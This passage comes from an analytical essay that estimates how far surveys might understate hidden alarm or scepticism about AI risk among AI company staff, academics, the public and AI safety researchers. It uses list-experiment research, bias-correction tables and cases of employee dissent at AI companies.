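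This run of statements has simpler explanations than people finally admitting what they had long believed. Some of them had probably changed their minds, as the word "now" in Christiano's statement suggests. Some had expressed similar views before and only got more attention this time. Journalists also look for more examples once a story is under way. To count a statement as formerly hidden alarm, we would need to know that the person already held the view and had avoided saying it, and we can rarely learn that from a public post.

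Hubinger spoke openly of extinction while holding a senior post at a leading company, which is evidence against the strong claim that nobody can do so and keep their job. But as head of alignment science he is paid to think about such dangers, and an engineer who trains models might be received less well. Coxon, who had worked on training models, made his accusation as he left. His resignation alone can't show that he would have suffered for saying the same thing and staying.

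A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of whether employees risk their jobs by voicing concerns about safety. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this and say the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that he regarded talking to METR as part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about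 safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But concealment depends partly on what the remaining employees believe. If they think the three lost their jobs for raising concerns, they have a reason to keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. If they accept the company's account, they may only become more careful with confidential documents. The researchers' fear of a chilling effect is plausible, but they are involved in the dispute, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. The case is some evidence of what may happen to employees who dissent, but it can't be used to estimate how many dissenters there are.

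### Is there unspoken scepticism in the AI safety community?

People who work on AI safety could also have hidden views, in the opposite direction. A researcher whose salary, friends and reputation depend on the idea that AI is very dangerous might come to doubt it and say nothing. All four of Blair and colleagues' conditions for bias could hold, since the researcher might lose standing or funding by answering honestly.

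There is even less evidence about hidden doubt among safety researchers than about hidden alarm among company staff. Field's survey included ten AI safety researchers, who on average disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their mean answer was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. That mean is consistent with one of them strongly agreeing. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of the ten answered. Seven answers with a mean of 1.57 add up to 11, which is the total if six people strongly disagreed and one strongly agreed.

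Most of these respondents came through a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with. A sceptic among them might have worried that someone in the fellowship would recognise their answers, as in any survey of a small group. But the answers varied on some statements. The safety researchers' mean was 2.57, not far below the neutral point of 3, on whether future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which Field treats as a typical sceptic's belief. So they were willing to depart from the expected view on at least some technical matters.

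Public estimates from safety researchers also vary widely. Irving's is 50%, while Hubinger's lower limit is 10%, though Hubinger's covers only the next decade. Evidently, a researcher who thinks the risk is 10% doesn't have to claim it is 50%. Saying 0.1% would take more courage, because many colleagues might ask why someone with that estimate was working on the problem at all.

People who reach such a low estimate may leave the field or never enter it. If so, those who remain will agree sincerely, and the apparent consensus will come from selection. The Harvard audience shows how strong selection can be before social pressure has any effect. Distinguishing sceptics who left from those who stayed and kept quiet would require exit interviews or a survey that followed researchers over several years.

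The lack of known cases of hidden scepticism among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it might seem. Alarmed employees have had several open letters to sign, and journalists eager to hear from them. Safety researchers have had no comparable letter in which to say anonymously that they think the danger is exaggerated, so sceptics have had fewer chances to record their views. Outside the safety community, scepticism is plainly not hidden. In Field's survey, 43% of all respondents called catastrophic risks overstated, and Dietterich criticised the AI Impacts questions under his own name.

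## How much hidden dissent or alarm about AI risk should we expect?

Nobody has measured hidden views about AI risk directly, so any estimate has to rely on research on other subjects. On that basis, an anonymous survey probably misses a few percentage points of alarm or dissent in most groups. A gap of 10 points wouldn't be surprising, especially if staff are answering questions about their own employer. Correcting for gaps this size would rarely turn a small minority into a majority, but half of the people in that minority could be hiding their view.

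### What would a typical bias do to a survey result?

Blair and colleagues note that researchers who know the direction and rough size of a bias may be able to correct a direct estimate for it. For AI risk we know neither, so the corrections below are only illustrative. The table adds three possible shortfalls to the share of people who report a view in an anonymous survey. The first, 3.5 points, is the average for underreporting in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The other two are 10 and 20 points. The spread of the list experiments suggests that about three in ten suspect questions have a shortfall of at least 10 points, and about one in twelve have one of at least 20. The brackets give the share of people holding the view who must have denied it, if nobody falsely claimed to hold it.

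| Share who report the view | True share if the shortfall is 3.5 points | If it is 10 points | If it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% (41% denied it) | 15% (67%) | 25% (80%) |
| 10% | 13.5% (26%) | 20% (50%) | 30% (67%) |
| 50% | 53.5% (7%) | 60% (17%) | 70% (29%) |

If 10% of people report a view in an anonymous survey, a majority could hold it only if the shortfall were more than 40 points, meaning that more than four in five holders denied it. In the surveys with known false negative rates, only Ugandan tax evaders and cheaters in one online game lied that often. But a view that 45% of people report could easily have majority support, since a shortfall of six points would be enough.

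We could instead assume that the share of people who deny their view carries over from other subjects, rather than the percentage-point gap between reported and true shares. In the election surveys that researchers checked against records, about 28% of nonvoters claimed to have voted. If 28% of people with an unpopular view denied it, a reported 10% would mean a true share of about 14%, and a reported 50% would mean about 69%. The increase is close to the 3.5-point correction for the rare view, but close to the 20-point correction for the common one. Estimates for common views therefore depend heavily on which assumption we choose.

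People can also exaggerate a view, which makes the true share lower than the poll figure. In the YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The true share would be 56.5% if people underreported this view by 3.5 points, but 41% if they overreported it by the average 12 points. Before correcting a figure, we need some idea of which answer people feel they are supposed to give, and that differs between groups.

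### Which past studies resemble each group?

Blair and colleagues' four conditions suggest which past studies to use for each group. The last column of the table gives judgements rather than measurements, for anonymous surveys run by an outside organisation.

| Group | Who might learn the answer | Which answer they prefer | What another answer could cost | Rough expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
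| Members of the public | A pollster, perhaps family | Unclear, perhaps some worry | Slight embarrassment | 0 to 4 points, in either direction |
| Academic researchers | The survey team, perhaps colleagues | Depends on the field and department | Reputation, perhaps grants | 0 to 10 points, in either direction |
| AI company staff, on AI in general | The employer | Depends on the company | Standing at work | 3 to 10 points of underreporting |
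| AI company staff, on their own employer | The employer | Approval | Job, shares, references | 10 to 20 points of underreported criticism |
| Sceptics in the AI safety community | Colleagues and funders | Concern about AI | Standing, funding, self-respect | 3 to 10 points of underreported doubt |

For the public, the best comparison is with online surveys about prejudice and voting for Donald Trump, in which list experiments found that people hid little. Worry about AI is much more respectable, and people don't risk their jobs by admitting it to a pollster such as YouGov. Question wording will probably affect the results more than concealment will.

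Academic researchers have more to lose, but they don't all face the same pressure. Some departments might find talk of extinction foolish, while others might look down on a colleague who dismissed it. The psychology professors in Clark and colleagues' study were reluctant to share certain beliefs at conferences but reported them in an anonymous survey. Their reluctance is therefore better evidence about public debate than about survey bias. For a survey, the average bias of 3.5 percentage points seems a reasonable starting estimate. About 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. If underreporting lowered that share by 3.5 points, the true share might be 43.5%, and if it lowered it by 10 points, the true share might be 50%.

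It is harder to estimate how much AI company staff hide their views. Blair and colleagues cite research on vote buying in Russia in which respondents may have had their employer in mind, since an employer can retaliate in ways that others can't. The closest comparisons are vote buying and criticism of authoritarian governments, which are both underreported by about 8 points on average. Unlike a government, a company can't imprison anyone, but it can often identify its staff from a few details. The gap for misconduct among auctioneers was much larger, at 25 points, but that estimate is less certain.

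How much staff hide probably also depends on what they would be admitting. In Kenya, voters freely admitted taking money from politicians but not that it had influenced their vote. An engineer might similarly admit that AI could kill everyone but not that her own company is making this more likely. At least at some companies, the first opinion is common among her managers, while the second accuses them of adding to the danger. This is why the table has separate rows for the two questions.

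In the experiments on attitudes to work, people seemed to exaggerate commitments such as valuing meaningful public service by an average of 21 percentage points. AI safety researchers may feel a similar pressure to believe in their mission, which could lead sceptics among them to hide their doubts. If 5% of researchers admitted to thinking the danger exaggerated and the bias were also 21 points, the true share would be 26%. Four in five sceptics would then have denied their view, which seems too high for an anonymous survey, so the table uses a lower range. Still, anonymity doesn't relieve any pressure that comes from the researchers themselves, and someone who has given ten years to a cause may not want to admit, even privately, that it matters less than they thought.

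### Could AI company staff hide more than average?

One reason to expect more concealment among staff is that others could easily identify them. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about their concerns. It plans to check that respondents work at these companies, partly through how it recruits them. As with the open letters, such checks may put off nervous employees.

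Employers also have considerable power over their staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't specify how the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to the researchers' letter, one of them, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If colleagues can't tell what the three did wrong, they can't tell what is safe to say, so the cautious response is to say less. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that staff at another AI company, which it doesn't name, could have learned a similar lesson when the company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

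Leaving a company can be expensive too. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. An employee whose savings are mostly unvested shares has a strong reason to avoid trouble.

Some staff may also have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. Current and former AI company employees wrote in a 2024 open letter, quoted by The Hill, that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

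Coxon wrote in his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. AIWI has documented six named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders raising concerns, and thinks anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure.

Most of this evidence is about public speech, though, and is much weaker evidence about anonymous surveys. The executives Coxon described had told a colleague about their fears, so they might well report them in a survey. The 16 anonymous insiders were willing to talk to journalists. A confidentiality agreement may forbid an engineer to describe an unreleased model, but saying "I think AI is very dangerous" doesn't reveal any company secret. The arguments that people hide their views apply more strongly to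 a survey run by their employer, because whoever reads the answers may also decide on promotions.

Companies can also promise not to punish people who speak up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says the company values good-faith disagreement and counts subtle mistreatment, such as deliberately isolating someone, as retaliation. If employees believe the policy, they have less reason to hide their concerns. The policy was nine months old when OpenAI fired the three researchers, so employees have to weigh it against what they think happened in that case.

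### Could they hide less than average?

The main reason to expect less concealment is that many people at AI companies already express alarm under their own names. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from leading AI companies since 2023.

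These people aren't all executives. In comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI warned of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Coxon and all three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October had signed by name in July, according to a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that a reader saved on the first day.

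But signing that letter didn't require much dissent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reprints a statement in which OpenAI said the world might at some point need to slow AI development and that it hoped to help develop the tools. An employee could therefore sign and still agree with the company. The letter doesn't give that protection to someone who thinks OpenAI should stop training new models today, or that the whole worry is silly.

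Another reason to expect less bias is that there may be no single approved answer, and people who can't tell which answer is safe have less reason to give a false one. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that a US senator accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale. An Anthropic employee may therefore have in mind alarmed colleagues, a hostile politician and nervous investors, who would all prefer different answers.

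That argument works better for the average than for individuals. Most employees probably know what their manager thinks, so some may play down their worry while others exaggerate it, even if these errors partly cancel in the average.

Staff at different companies may also differ in how freely they speak. On the first-day list of signers, 35% of those from Google were anonymous (67 of 191), compared with 24% from Anthropic (128 of 533) and 18% from both OpenAI (58 of 330) and Meta (11 of 62). Google's staff may have been more afraid, or more of its cautious employees may have decided to sign. Either way, a single estimate for "AI company staff" could be quite wrong for any one company.

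There is more reason to expect people to hide criticism of their own employer than general alarm about AI risk. In an outside survey, concealment of 3 to 10 percentage points is plausible for general alarm, and 10 to 20 points for criticism of the employer. The upper end of each range seems more likely if the employer runs the survey.

### What if the answer is a probability?

List experiments use yes-or-no items, but many surveys on AI risk ask for a probability. The 3.5 points are a share of respondents, while AI Impacts' median of 5% is the probability that a typical respondent gives. Adding the two would therefore not show that researchers really believe the risk is 8.5%.

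People answering a probability question can also shade their answer without reversing it. A researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 30% may say 15%, which is neither honest nor a full denial. Bursztyn and colleagues define the bias in a way that covers this, as the gap between a person's true answer, y*, and the answer, y, that they give when they expect others to judge it against a norm, N. A simple way to model shading is

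y = y* + w(N − y*)

where w is zero for an honest person and one for somebody who simply repeats the norm.

Suppose 100 researchers all think the respectable answer is 5%, and each reports a number halfway between that and their private belief (w = 0.5). Forty believe the risk is 2% and say 3.5%, 35 believe it is 8% and say 6.5%, and 25 believe it is 30% and say 17.5%.

| Result | Privately | In the survey | Difference |
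|---|---|---|---|
| Share who put the risk at 3% or more | 60% | 100% | +40 points |
| Share who put it at 10% or more | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Share who put it at 20% or more | 25% | 0% | −25 points |
| Median probability | 8% | 6.5% | −1.5 points |
| Mean probability | 11.1% | 8.05% | −3.05 points |

The same dishonesty looks like massive overreporting, no bias or severe underreporting, depending on the cut-off. A researcher who turned the probability into a yes-or-no item for a list experiment would have to choose one cut-off, and might learn little about the bias at others.

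If people shade in this way, some statistics are more reliable than others. Suppose the norm among AI researchers is 5%, the same as the median answer in AI Impacts' survey. Anyone who privately believes 5% has no reason to change it, and nobody else crosses from one side of 5% to the other, so the median is right however much people shade. The mean is more fragile. If everyone moved a quarter of the way towards 5%, a reported mean of 16.2% would imply a private mean of

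(16.2 − 0.25 × 5) / 0.75 ≈ 20%

Nobody knows whether researchers think of 5% as the norm, or whether they misstate their views at all. Some may exaggerate the risk to draw attention to it.

Many people may have no settled probability to hide. Someone might sincerely say 2% after a frustrating day with a chatbot and 10% after reading about a cyberattack.

People without settled views may answer differently in different survey formats, which can look like concealment. Suppose that 30% of the public have no firm opinion on whether AI threatens humanity. If half of them say yes to a friendly interviewer but only a third say yes online, the two surveys will differ by 5 points, even though nobody has hidden anything. That is more than the average underreporting in list experiments. This problem is probably worst among the public. Safety researchers have usually thought about the question for years,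 so a difference between their answers in two formats would be better evidence that they were hiding something.

### What should change these estimates?

The most useful new evidence would come from comparing how similar people answer under different degrees of protection. If staff reported much more alarm to an outside organisation than to their employer, we should raise the estimates for surveys that employers run. If people's answers barely changed after they left a company, we should lower those estimates. When AIWI publishes a report on its survey, the results could show how many employees have concerns they haven't raised and why. But employees who trust a whistleblowing organisation enough to answer may be more worried than the rest, so a high figure would be weaker evidence of widespread concern than the same figure from a survey of all staff.

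A second letter making roughly the same requests as *Pacing the Frontier* could also help show whether OpenAI staff have become more afraid to give their names. In July, before the firings, only 18% of the signers from OpenAI were anonymous. A much higher share now would suggest that fear had grown, though a change in who signed could also raise the share.

People's beliefs about their colleagues can also be evidence of hidden views. Bursztyn and colleagues describe studies that asked some people how many others "would say" they agree with a policy and asked a different group how many "would truly agree". The two groups gave similar answers, which suggested little dishonesty on those subjects. A large difference among AI company staff would suggest that they think their colleagues are hiding their views. They could be wrong, so this should raise the estimate of hidden dissent or alarm only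 a little.

Another statement of alarm from a chief executive should barely change our estimate of how much others conceal. It is evidence that this person speaks openly, and it may encourage staff who agree, but we can learn little from it about employees who disagree.

Public silence is also weak evidence. Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees and we think it equally likely that 50 or 300 of them hold some unpopular view. None of them has said so in public. If each holder has a 0.2% chance of speaking up in a given year, the probability that nobody speaks is

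0.998^50 ≈ 90% with 50 holders, and 0.998^300 ≈ 55% with 300

Silence is then about 1.6 times as likely with 50 holders as with 300, so a year of it should raise our confidence in the smaller number only from 50% to 62%. If each holder had a 2% chance of speaking, silence would be more than 150 times as likely with 50 holders, and we could be almost certain of the smaller number. So how much we can learn from silence depends on how willing people are to speak, which we don't know.

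If we hold fixed how willing dissenters are to speak up, silence can't be evidence that there are many of them, because it is at least as likely when there are fewer. Someone who claims that a quiet company must be full of frightened dissenters needs separate evidence that people there are frightened.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", as saying that the government's attempt to play the companies off against each other "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If employees wait for a colleague to speak first, a group of 300 can stay as quiet as a group of 50.
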